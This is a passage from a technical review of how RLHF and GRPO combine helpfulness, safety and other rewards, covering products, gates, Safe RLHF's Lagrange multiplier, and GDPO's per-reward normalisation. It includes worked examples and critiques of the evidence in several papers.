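The controlled pair is good evidence for safe-completion training as a whole, but it provides little evidence about multiplication because the experiment replaced the entire refusal-training stack, including the fine-tuning examples and the behaviour that the reward models scored. A model trained on h − ν(1 − s), with the same examples and the same two scores, would show how much the product matters, but the paper doesn't report one.

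The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts mostly shows that the model learned to replace bare refusals with better ones, which was the aim. The helpfulness scale gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to a reply that educates the user about safety and 3 to one with useful alternatives. Indirect helpfulness rewards the same improvements during training.

### The algebra of a product

In OpenAI's announcement, Yuan and colleagues describe the design as a "safety constraint" combined with helpfulness maximisation. The product is a constraint only at s = 0, where no amount of helpfulness can raise the reward. Everywhere else it allows trades, as its logarithm makes plain:

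log(h · s) = log h + log s

The logarithm of a product of rewards is an equally weighted sum of their logarithms. The table compares the product with a hard gate at s = 0.9 and with a conditional bonus that gives a reward of s, plus h if s is at least 0.9.

| Response | h | s | Product | Hard gate | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
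| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| D | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

The product ranks A above B because A's greater helpfulness makes up for its safety score of 0.6. The hard gate and the bonus both rank B above A. But the hard gate gives no reward for safety beyond the threshold, so it ranks C above D and encourages the policy to settle right at the threshold.

The exchange rate in a product also varies. Near any point, one unit of safety s is worth h/s units of helpfulness h. If a perfectly safe response has h = 0.9, helpfulness must rise by 0.1 to offset a drop in safety from 1 to 0.9. If h = 0.2, a rise of about 0.02 is enough. A product therefore penalizes a loss of safety least when the safe response is unhelpful, which is often the case with malicious requests.

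Indirect helpfulness reduces this problem. Suppose a bare refusal has h = 0.2 and s = 1, while a harmful answer has h = 0.9 and s = 0.25. The harmful answer has the higher product, 0.225 against 0.2. If the refusal includes good alternatives and its h rises to 0.6, its product rises to 0.6, well above the harmful answer's. The broad definition of helpfulness may therefore matter as much as the multiplication.

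A designer who wants a stricter product can use h · s^k with k above 1. In the table, B scores higher than A once k exceeds about 1.36. But the logarithm of this product is log h + k log s, so k is a weight that the designer has to choose.

OpenAI's definition of s limits the damage, because severe violations are supposed to score exactly 0 and only borderline ones fall in between. The trade between A and B then involves only minor violations. In practice, this depends on how reliably the safety model gives severe violations a 0.

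Even a hard gate lets a policy trade compliance for reward when passing is uncertain. An answer that earns h if it passes, and passes with probability s, earns h · s on average. If one way of answering earns 1.0 but passes the judge only 60 per cent of the time, it averages 0.6, which beats a more cautious way that earns 0.5 and always passes. Xu and colleagues prove that CRPG approaches both the best reward and full compliance, but only for the case where the best policy for the gated reward always passes, which excludes this example.

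### A sum that behaves like a logical AND

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, reach a product from a different direction. They call a response good on some quality if people would prefer it to a reference response, and want training to favour responses that are good on every quality. For each reward model they compute

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

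where r_ref is the reference response's score. As in CGPO, σ(r − r_ref) estimates the probability that the response beats its reference. Adding the values of u gives the logarithm of the product of these probabilities. If the judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the response is good on every quality at once.

In their example, one response has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities. Another has a 0.45 chance on the first and 0.99 on the second. The raw scores are log-odds, and their sums tie at about 4.4 (2.20 + 2.20 and −0.20 + 4.60), so the second response's excellent second quality fully offsets its poor first one. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response is clearly ahead after the transformation.

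Independence here means that, for a given prompt and response, knowing the verdict on one quality doesn't help predict the verdict on another. This fails when both verdicts depend on the same uncertain fact. For example, if an answer recommends a drug dose and nobody is sure the dose is correct, its correctness determines both whether the answer is helpful and whether it is harmful.

The transformation also makes improving a poor response count for more than improving a good one. When a response is far below its reference, raising r by 1 raises u by almost 1. Going from 4 to 5 points above the reference raises u by only about 0.01. The policy therefore gains little from pushing a good score higher, which limits how much it can gain by exploiting errors in the reward model. Unlike a hard gate, the transformation still rewards improvement in responses that are far from good enough.

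Wang and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Their baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores. They tried nine weights and reported the best. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Using the transformed sum produced more wins than the baseline, both with PPO and when the researchers drew up to 191 responses and kept the one with the highest combined score.

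That second test is better evidence for products than the GPT-5 experiment. Picking the best of several responses depends only on how the formula ranks them, and the sum of logarithms ranks them the same way as the product of probabilities. The test therefore compares a product with a tuned weighted sum of the same reward models' scores, without any training. But the measure of success favours the product, because it requires a response to do well on both qualities. A developer who would accept a small loss on one quality for a large gain on the other might prefer the sum.

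The method still has settings that act like weights. A low reference value for one quality is easy to meet, so training concentrates on the other. The researchers set both reference values to the original model's median when picking among samples, and raised the one for helpfulness to the 75th percentile for PPO.

Taking the logarithm of the product matters when training averages over many responses. Suppose a policy's product score is 1 half the time and 0.01 the other half. Its average score is 0.505, but its average logarithm is the same as that of a policy that always scores 0.1. Averaging the logarithm therefore penalizes occasional severe failures much more heavily than averaging the product does.

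### When the gate stays closed

The standard objection to gates is that a policy cannot learn from a gate that almost never opens. If every response in a GRPO group fails the gate, all the rewards are zero and the group adds nothing to the update, even if some responses nearly passed.

When passing is rare, groups often contain no passing response. If each response has a 1 per cent chance of passing, a group of 8 has a 92 per cent chance of containing no success, and a group of 64 has a 53 per cent chance. Combining several requirements can easily make passing this rare. If a response has a 50 per cent chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements, it has about a 0.1 per cent chance of meeting them all.

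Multiplying the scores avoids the problem as long as few of them are exactly zero. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even products of 0.001 and 0.002 produce advantages of normal size. But differences that small may be mostly noise from the reward models.

One reply to the objection is to switch on the gate only after training the policy to pass reasonably often. OpenAI's supervised stage has this effect, since the policy has already seen many safe and useful answers when reinforcement learning begins. Xu and colleagues start with 3,000 steps of DPO and report much better results than without them, although their stated reason is to make fuller use of the preference data. When no response to a prompt passes, CRRAFT uses the stored baseline response if that passes, and otherwise skips the prompt. Skipping avoids a useless update, but the policy learns nothing about the hardest prompts.

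Another reply is to give partial credit. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards for tasks with several pass-or-fail checks. The all-pass reward multiplies the results, so it is 1 only if every check passes. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of checks passed.

The first experiment used a toy task in which a small policy fills in a three-line program. For each number from 1 to 60, the program must print one word if the number is divisible by 3, another if it is divisible by a second number, a combined word if both apply, and the number itself otherwise. With the all-pass reward, the policy never became reliable within 512,000 sampled programs. With partial credit, it reached a 90 per cent success rate in three of five runs when the second number was 5, and in one of five when it was 11.

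The failures with 11 illustrate the risk of partial credit. Only one number up to 60, 33, is divisible by both 3 and 11. Partway through training, the policies passed 98 per cent of the checks on average but had a 0.03 per cent chance of handling 33 correctly. A program that gets everything else right already earns 59/60 of the reward, so fixing the last case would add little. Gates are meant to prevent this kind of compensation.

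Partial credit helped less consistently on more realistic tasks. The table shows the percentage of problems on which a language model met every requirement, including a correct mathematical answer in the last two rows.

| Task | Before RL | All-pass | Pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems (MBPP), 0.6B model | 30.0 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Python problems (MBPP), 4B model | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
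| Competition programming (APPS) | 20.5 | 23.6 | 23.3 |
| Up to five instructions (IFM5) | 27.1 | 56.4 | 57.1 |
| Varied instructions (MulDimIF) | 57.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| Mathematics with instructions (MathIF), no reasoning | 5.7 | 20.2 | 19.3 |
| Mathematics with instructions (MathIF), with reasoning | 6.2 | 22.6 | 30.7 |

In the first five rows, the two rewards gave nearly the same results. The models there already met every requirement at least a fifth of the time, so many groups would have contained a success. Both MathIF settings started from about 6 per cent, but partial credit made a large difference only when the model reasoned first, so a low starting rate is not enough to predict when partial credit will help.

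Yamashita and colleagues propose a way to learn from partial success without letting success on one check make up for failure on another. Their method ranks one response above another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. If each passes a check that the other fails, the method leaves the pair unranked. Training then raises the probability of rankings that agree with these comparisons. On the toy task, every run reached 90 per cent success after about 100,000 programs. The method also beat both GRPO rewards on every task in the table, reaching 44.7 per cent on MBPP with the smaller model and 33.8 per cent on MathIF with reasoning. As with a closed gate, the method provides no signal when no response in a group ranks above another.

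Conditional bonuses and Llama 2's switch also give partial credit. Both reward progress towards the threshold but withhold the main reward until the response reaches it.

The remaining reply is a curriculum, which matches prompt difficulty to the policy's ability. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) uses a second model to compare pairs of the policy's responses. When the responses no longer differ in quality, this tutor adds one requirement to the prompt. The new requirement must be compatible with the earlier ones, so that a single response can still satisfy them all. This deals with prompts that have become too easy, but the same approach could keep a gate from closing if training began with one requirement and added the next when the policy passed often enough.

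A curriculum can also be built from failures. Yamashita and colleagues describe an earlier method, HiR, that takes a response meeting only some of the prompt's instructions and rewrites the prompt to include only the instructions that were met. The response then counts as a success on this easier prompt.

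## The case for a separate cost model and a Lagrange multiplier

With the constrained method, the designer sets a limit on the average cost, and the penalty weight can change as the policy changes. This is useful because a weight large enough to correct an unsafe policy may be far too large once the policy is safe.

Dai and colleagues at Peking University based Safe RLHF on the claims that annotators and models should judge harm separately from helpfulness, and that the relative weight of the two should change during training. The two claims need separate evidence, because a designer can split the scores and still keep the weight fixed.

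### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Annotators label the training data in two stages. First they mark each response safe or unsafe, where safe means it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm. Then they compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If they made only one comparison, they would have to decide which quality matters more.

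The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons alone. The cost model learns from the harm comparisons and the safety labels together. For each pair of responses, its loss is

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

where response 1 is the more harmful of the two, and s is +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless. The first term rewards the cost model for ranking the pair correctly. The other two reward it for giving harmful responses positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

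Suppose the cost model gives a harmful answer a cost of 2 and a refusal a cost of −1. The ranking term is 0.05 and the label terms are 0.13 and 0.31, so the loss is 0.49. If both costs rose by 3, the ranking term would stay the same, because the gap would still be 3. But the refusal would have a cost of 2, so its label term would rise from 0.31 to 2.13 and the total loss would be 2.18.

The label terms set the zero point of the cost scale. A model trained only on comparisons could add any constant to all its costs without changing its loss, so a limit on the average cost would have no fixed meaning. Dai and colleagues describe each label as a comparison with an imaginary response of zero cost, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

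Each of the three rounds used newly trained reward and cost models. On test data, the cost models identified the more harmful response in 74 to 76 per cent of pairs. The sign of the predicted cost correctly classified 96 per cent of responses as harmful or harmless in the first round, and about 85 per cent in the next two.

Splitting the scores also requires more computation. PPO needs a prediction of each expected score, so the method uses a cost critic as well as a reward critic. With the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the cost model, it uses six networks, compared with four for ordinary PPO. A designer can save memory by adding a cost head, a second output on a network that already predicts reward, but the two predictions then share most of their parameters.

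### How λ enters the update

The two critics give every token a reward advantage and a cost advantage. The training program computes a PPO objective from each and combines them as

(reward objective − λ · cost objective) / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the update steady. The reward's share is 1/(1 + λ) and the cost's share is λ/(1 + λ), so they always add up to 1. The reward's share is half when λ is 1 and a tenth when λ is 9.

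As λ rises, the KL penalty could become negligible next to the cost term. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues subtract half of the penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. After division by 1 + λ, the penalty's weight is β/2 whatever the value of λ, so raising λ does not weaken the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ, as in the max-min problem of the constrained method. The limit d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, so in those later rounds the average response had to be well inside the safe region.

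One batch gives a noisy estimate of the average cost, so the program uses a moving average of recent costs. The multiplier then changes by

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · (moving average of C − d)

where α is the step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero. The extra factor of λ comes from calculus, since it is how fast λ changes when ln λ changes.

The table shows three updates with the third round's settings (a starting λ of 1, α = 0.04 and d = −3). The costs are invented. The moving average starts at 0, and each new batch counts for half of it.

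| Update | Batch cost | Moving average | Excess over limit | New λ | Cost's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1.083 | 52.0% |
| 2 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 1.131 | 53.1% |
| 3 | −6 | −4 | −1 | 1.081 | 52.0% |

In the first update, for example, ln λ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, so λ becomes 1.083. In the second update, the policy has already reached the limit of −3, but λ keeps rising because the moving average still includes the earlier, more harmful batches. λ falls only at the third update, when the policy is far below the limit.

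### Seven fixed weights against a moving one

Dai and colleagues object that a fixed ratio risks "over-emphasizing one objective at the expense of the other". A multiplier changes with the current policy, so it can be large while the policy is unsafe and shrink once the policy meets the limit. They also argue that tuning weights by hand makes it slow to adapt a system to a new use.

To test this, they trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model based on Meta's LLaMA, on R − νC with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the original Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

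The paper concludes that weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more over-optimised one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but the improvements were still smaller than with Safe RLHF. The paper plots the win rates without listing the numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

The comparison isolates the effect of the changing weight only if both methods used the same cost model, and they may not have. Dai and colleagues write that Safe RLHF reduces to the fixed-weight method if the cost model can no longer classify and λ stops changing. This could mean that the fixed-weight method's cost model had no label terms.

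The grid of fixed weights is also coarse in the range that matters. If the weights are converted to shares in the same way as λ, the cost's share jumps from 50 per cent at ν = 1 to 67 per cent at ν = 2 and 83 per cent at ν = 5. A weight between these, such as 1.5 or 3, might have matched the multiplier. Safe RLHF also required manual choices, since its starting λ, step size and limit all changed between rounds.

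Dai and colleagues don't mention repeating runs with different random seeds. Training runs with identical settings can produce different results, so with a single result per weight we can't separate this variation from the effect of the method.

The KL penalty may have differed as well. Dai and colleagues don't say whether they divided the fixed-weight reward by 1 + ν. If they didn't, then at ν = 1 the KL penalty would have been as strong as in Safe RLHF, but at ν = 100 it would have been about 50 times weaker relative to the other scores. Some of the trouble at high weights could then come from the policy drifting too far from the reference model rather than from the fixed ratio.

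The judge's instructions mix helpfulness with harmlessness. The harmlessness prompt instructs GPT-4 to favour responses that follow the user's instructions, and adds that an already safe response should try to offer more helpful information. A bare refusal could therefore lose on harmlessness for being unhelpful, which would count against models trained with the heaviest penalties.

All of these runs also started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, released in 2023, which gave harmful responses to about half of the evaluation prompts. A policy that starts so far from the limit requires a lot of adjustment to the weight during training, and a newer model that is already mostly safe might require less.

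A more decisive test would record the value at which λ settles and train a new policy with the weight fixed there. If the new policy did as well as the first, the multiplier would have mainly helped find a good constant. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) describes a method that computes the best multiplier first and then holds it fixed while the policy trains. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also reduces the Safe RLHF problem to a search over the single number λ. Both rely on duality, the mathematical link between a limit and a weight.

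### Evidence for separating the scores

The case for separate labels rests on other experiments. Dai and colleagues had annotators relabel the first round's responses with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed on 61.65 per cent of these judgements, compared with 69.00 per cent for helpfulness and 66.53 per cent for safety when they judged the two separately. Two people guessing between two responses would agree about half the time, so agreement on the single preference was low and separate labels improved it only modestly.

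Annotators' agreement with the researchers also dropped, from at least 90 per cent for split labels to below 80 per cent. The first figure partly reflects the researchers' rule of accepting a batch of split labels only if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of a sample.

A policy trained with PPO on the single preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. That run also lacked the multiplier, so it does not isolate the effect of separate labels. A run with separate scores and a fixed weight would, and the seven fixed-weight runs come close to this. Dai and colleagues use those runs only to argue for the multiplier.

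Another experiment replaced the cost model with a safety classifier, which learns from the safe and unsafe labels but not from comparisons. Harmlessness improved much less. Dai and colleagues conclude that the comparisons determine which direction the policy should move in and the labels determine when the multiplier should stop pushing it.

Pandit and colleagues, whose fixed hinge penalty was described earlier, reached the opposite result with a cost model trained only on labels. They argue that comparisons can outweigh labels in training, because K responses give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels. In their example, one safe response has a cost of −0.9, and a second safe response is slightly more harmful. With about five responses, the second ends up with a cost of 0.1, which wrongly classifies it as unsafe.

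That example does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which has two label terms for every comparison, one for each response. Each response therefore has as many label terms as comparisons, however many responses there are. With that loss, the second response in the example gets a cost of −0.45, which has the correct sign.

The tests by Pandit and colleagues are harder to dismiss. They collected a Safe RLHF model's responses to 1,000 prompts, and human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were safe. The Safe RLHF cost model classed only 94 of the 1,000 as safe. The researchers attribute this to its sensitivity to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", which often appear in refusals. But since the model flagged nine-tenths of all responses, its safety threshold of zero may simply be wrong for these prompts. Either fault would make a limit on the average cost stricter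 than the designer intended, and λ would rise to enforce it.

In the best-known Safe RLHF result, human annotators judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's after three rounds. Human evaluators also rated the final model 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which converts wins in paired comparisons into ratings.

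These figures show that the whole procedure worked on this model, but not how much the multiplier contributed, because each round also used new responses, labels, reward models and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded to its training data. No fixed-weight system went through the same three rounds for comparison.

### Lag, overshoot and step size

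The multiplier λ responds to violations that have already happened. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, describe how λ in control tasks cannot jump to the right value when a violation begins, and how this delay can make the cost swing above and below the limit.

The Safe RLHF update is especially slow when λ is small. With α = 0.04 and an average cost that stays 2 above the limit, λ takes 7 updates to double from 1, but more than 60 to double from 0.1. A policy that has been safe for a long time can therefore become unsafe well before the penalty recovers.

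When λ is large, the same rule makes it grow faster and faster. If the excess stayed at 2, λ would rise from 1 to 4 after 10 updates, to 16 after 13 and to more than 8,000 after 15. Training would normally reduce the excess long before then, but the excess could stay high if the policy cannot meet the limit or the cost model's zero point is in the wrong place.

A smaller step size prevents the runaway but lengthens the lag. In *L3Ms*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024) found learned multipliers "extremely sensitive" to this choice.

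Even a constant, moderate step size can make λ and the policy oscillate. When the policy is too harmful, λ rises. By the time the policy has become safe, λ is too high, so the policy grows overcautious. Then λ falls too far and the cycle begins again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with two quantities that affect each other in the same way. With a step size of 0.1 and a coupling strength of 1, they circle the solution and move about 0.5 per cent further from it at every step.

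The average of all the positions during training may still converge to the solution, but this is of little help to developers, because they release the last policy rather than an average.

Li, Ju and Shroff also give an example with a policy that chooses between two responses. One has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.7, and the other has a reward of 0 and a cost of −0.3. To keep the average cost at or below 0, the policy can choose the first response at most 30 per cent of the time. The reference model already chooses it 30 per cent of the time, so it is already the best policy. With a step size of 0.6, ordinary updates never converged to that policy, even with a KL penalty.

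Their remedy is to anticipate the next change by updating the multiplier with 2g − (previous g) instead of the latest gradient g. In the worked example above, the excess cost falls from 2 to 1 between the first and second updates. The ordinary rule keeps raising λ, but the modified rule leaves it almost unchanged because the excess is already shrinking.

They tested this rule on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from the first Safe RLHF round. It gave higher reward and better safety than ordinary updates. However, they deliberately used large steps. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, where Dai and colleagues used between 0.01 and 0.04, and the policy's learning rate was about five times higher than theirs. The experiment shows that anticipation helps when training is unstable, but it provides little evidence about whether it helps with a carefully tuned multiplier. The scores also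 came from the same reward and cost models that trained the policies.

A barrier avoids the delay by acting before a violation. Dhillon et al. and Yang et al. both use a logarithmic barrier, which sets the weight on cost directly from the current margin below the limit, so no separate multiplier has to adjust first. With a typical setting, the weight is 0.1 when the margin is 1, rises to 1 when the margin is 0.1, and stays at 10 when the margin is 0.01 or less.

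Yang and colleagues say that the multiplier method, by contrast, applies no penalty until the policy crosses the limit. This claim is too strong for Safe RLHF, where λ starts above zero and never falls all the way to zero, so some penalty always applies.

Dhillon and colleagues compared the multiplier with a barrier by training LLaMA-7B on instruction data while requiring minimum average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both met the requirements, but the multiplier exceeded them and had a higher prediction error on the instruction data, at least 0.822 compared with 0.804 to 0.820 for the barrier. The differences are small, and the multiplier's result depends on a step size that they found hard to choose.

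### Safe RLHF-V and later tests

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with Safe RLHF, extended the method to models that read images as well as text. The team found that ordinary multiplier updates could make the model collapse, so they capped λ.

During training, λ rose quickly to the cap and stayed there while the policy became safer. It then oscillated while the cost was near the limit, and finally fell to zero. While λ was at the cap, the method was a fixed-weight penalty whose weight the researchers had chosen.

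The cost model needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked 82 per cent of pairs correctly and the cost model 55 per cent, barely better than chance. The cost model reached 79 per cent with 15,000 comparisons.

Ji and colleagues also tested Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer model from Alibaba, starting the multiplier at several values and either freezing it or letting it change during training. Results varied widely across the runs with a frozen multiplier, and at the extremes the model produced gibberish. The runs with a changing multiplier all ended with win rates of about 70 per cent against the original model for both helpfulness and safety, as judged by GPT-4o.

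This is good evidence that a multiplier saves the designer from searching for a weight, but weaker evidence that it beats the best fixed weight. A frozen run keeps its starting value throughout, while a run that updates the multiplier can correct a bad one, so the frozen runs were bound to vary more.

In the main comparison, Safe RLHF-V improved both helpfulness and safety for all three models on all five test sets, but it was not always the safest method. On the researchers' own test set, LLaVA-1.5-7B won 95.7 per cent of safety comparisons against the original model when trained with PPO for safety alone, and 57.9 per cent when trained with Safe RLHF-V. The other methods in the comparison each trained on a single kind of preference, so none of them combined the helpfulness and safety scores with fixed weights.

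Evidence from outside the original group is mixed. Using the same cost model for both, Pandit and colleagues got safer responses from their fixed weight than from a multiplier. *JudgePanel* (2026), on training a compact model to judge responses, reports that adaptive weights outperformed fixed ones, but its rule is not a Lagrange multiplier. Each weight rises quickly when its score is below a target and falls slowly when the score is above it, within set bounds.

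*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes its scores from the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues trained on their three rounds of data. It applies a capped multiplier to Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters.

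## The case for normalising each reward separately within a group

Under GRPO, the weight a designer gives a penalty often differs from its effective weight in the policy update. In an earlier example, a small length penalty determined the whole update once every response was correct. The same happens when four responses all fail the task and two of them incur a penalty λ. The total rewards are 0, 0, −λ and −λ. Their mean is −λ/2 and their standard deviation is λ/2, so sum-then-normalise gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1 whether λ is 0.001 or 1,000.

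The weight matters again once the task reward varies within the group. In a second group, two responses succeed and earn 1, two fail and earn 0, and one success and one failure incur the penalty. The table shows how far the penalty lowers a response's advantage in each group.

| λ | Summed first, all fail | Summed first, half succeed | Standardised separately, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
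| 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |

With λ at 0.01, the penalty counts a hundred times as much in the first group as in the second. Standardising each score separately and then multiplying by the weight removes this difference. If the designer instead multiplies the penalty by λ before standardising it, λ cancels in every group.

### A bounded reward that took over training

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports this effect with a small added reward instead of a penalty. Language models were trained as agents in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step the model also predicted its next observation and received an added reward of λ times the change in its prediction score since the previous step. These added rewards sum to at most λ over an episode. In the main runs λ was 0.1, which is 1%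 of the reward for success.

Success was rare early in training, however, and in many groups every attempt failed. In these groups the task reward is constant, so most of the variation comes from the prediction scores, and GRPO's normalisation scales that variation up to the usual size. The policy then learns to make its surroundings predictable. It explores less and succeeds less often, which produces more groups in which every attempt fails. One collapsed policy visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent.

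Changing λ tenfold did not help. With λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the success rate ended at 1, 0 and 1 per cent, and the largest advantages in all-fail groups were about 7, 9 and 7. Values this large are possible because the program standardised over every step of all four attempts, up to 200 values together. λ cancels exactly only when the prediction score supplies all the variation. A small penalty for invalid actions also varied within these groups, but Wang points out that the runs without a prediction reward had the same penalty and never collapsed.

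The next table gives success rates on 140 games for a 4-billion-parameter model. Where it lists several figures, they come from separate training runs.

| Rewards | Normalisation | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | GRPO | 42.9, 40.7, 48.6 |
| Task and prediction | GRPO | 0.7, 0.0 |
| Task and prediction | GRPO, all-fail groups dropped | 40.7 |
| Task and prediction | Mean subtracted, no division | 52.9 |
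| Task only | Mean subtracted, no division | 57.9 |
| Task and prediction | Each standardised separately | 27.9, 32.1 |

These results are strong evidence that dividing by the group's standard deviation caused the collapse, since removing that one step prevented it. Separate normalisation also prevented the collapse, but its results are less encouraging. Both runs ended below the matching runs without any prediction reward, by 15 and 9 points, though the confidence intervals overlap.

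Wang attributes the shortfall to how the two remedies treat small differences. Without division, the prediction score has less effect on training as the responses' scores become more alike. Separate normalisation prevents this by rescaling even tiny differences to the same standard size before the weight λ is applied, so λ sets the size of the effect.

### Different totals, identical advantages

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that rewards should be normalised separately because summing them first discards information. In their example, the policy samples two responses and each receives two pass-or-fail rewards, so a response's total is 0, 1 or 2. They normalise with the sample standard deviation, which is calculated using one less than the group size.

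| Totals of the two responses | Summed first | Standardised separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

In the second row, one response beats the other on both rewards, so the researchers want that row to produce a stronger update than a row with a win on only one. Summing the rewards before normalising gives all three rows the same advantages. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before summing, which makes the second row's advantages twice as large as the others'. Its final step divides every group's advantages by the same batch-wide number, so that ratio is preserved. Without this final step, some training runs failed to converge.

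Liu and colleagues also count how many different sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces many more as the number of responses or rewards grows. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves generally that responses with equal total rewards always get equal advantages when the program sums the rewards first, but generally not when it standardises each reward first.

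More distinctions are useful only if they reflect something the designer wants. Suppose three of four responses are correct and two of the four have the right format, as follows.

| Response | Correct | Format | Summed first | Standardised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.58 |

A designer who gives the two rewards equal weight treats A and B as equally good. Separate normalisation ranks A higher because it penalises a failure more when most responses succeed than when half do. If only one of the four had been correct, the same rule would have favoured the rare correct answer. The extra information is how common each quality is in the group, which may or may not be a good reason to prefer one response.

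One of the paper's examples fails for a related reason. Three responses score 1, 1, 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 on the second, so each has a total of 1. Because the second reward is the opposite of the first, the standardised scores cancel. GDPO therefore gives every response an advantage of zero, just as GRPO does, although Liu and colleagues write that the advantages would be non-zero. With equal weights and two pass-or-fail rewards, the scores cancel whenever every total is 1.

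### GDPO against GRPO

The first experiment trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. Each response received a format reward of 0 or 1 for its structure and a correctness reward between −3 and 3 for how well its calls matched the right ones. The policy sampled four responses per prompt and trained for 100 steps. The figures are averages over five runs on BFCL-v3, a function-calling benchmark.

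| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Before RL | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B | GRPO without division | 29.3 | 0 |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3B | Before RL | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO's lead is consistent but modest. The 0 per cent for GRPO without division is more surprising, because the same change rescued the ALFWorld agents. Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training. Another possible explanation is that the two rewards have different ranges: two responses can differ by 6 points on correctness but by only 1 on format. When responses tie on correctness, ordinary GRPO scales their format differences up to full size, and without the division those differences stay small. This amplification ruined the ALFWorld agents, for whom the small score was a distraction,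 but it may be how these models learned the format their designers needed.

The unequal ranges also complicate the comparison with GDPO, which puts both rewards on the same scale and so gives format more weight. A GRPO run with a larger format reward would show how much of GDPO's lead comes from this extra weight, but the paper doesn't report one.

The mathematics experiment used two binary (0 or 1) rewards, one for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The policy sampled 16 responses per problem and trained for 500 steps. The table gives results on AIME 2024.

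| Model | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Accuracy, GDPO (%) | Too long, GRPO (%) | Too long, GDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1 | 29.4 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2 | 53.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 54.6 | 56.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The smallest model gained most, and it also did better with GDPO on the four other test sets. After about 400 steps of its GRPO run, correctness began to fall and the longest responses grew sharply. For the two larger models, accuracy on the other four sets differed by less than a point in either direction. The larger models' gains of two to three points on AIME 2024 amount to about one problem each, because the test has only 30 problems.

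The improvement in length is easier to explain. Both methods nearly maximised the length reward within about 100 steps, so overlong responses became rare, and separate normalisation penalises rare failures more heavily. Suppose half of the 16 responses are correct and one is too long. With equal weights, GRPO penalises being too long exactly as much as being wrong, while GDPO penalises it about twice as much.

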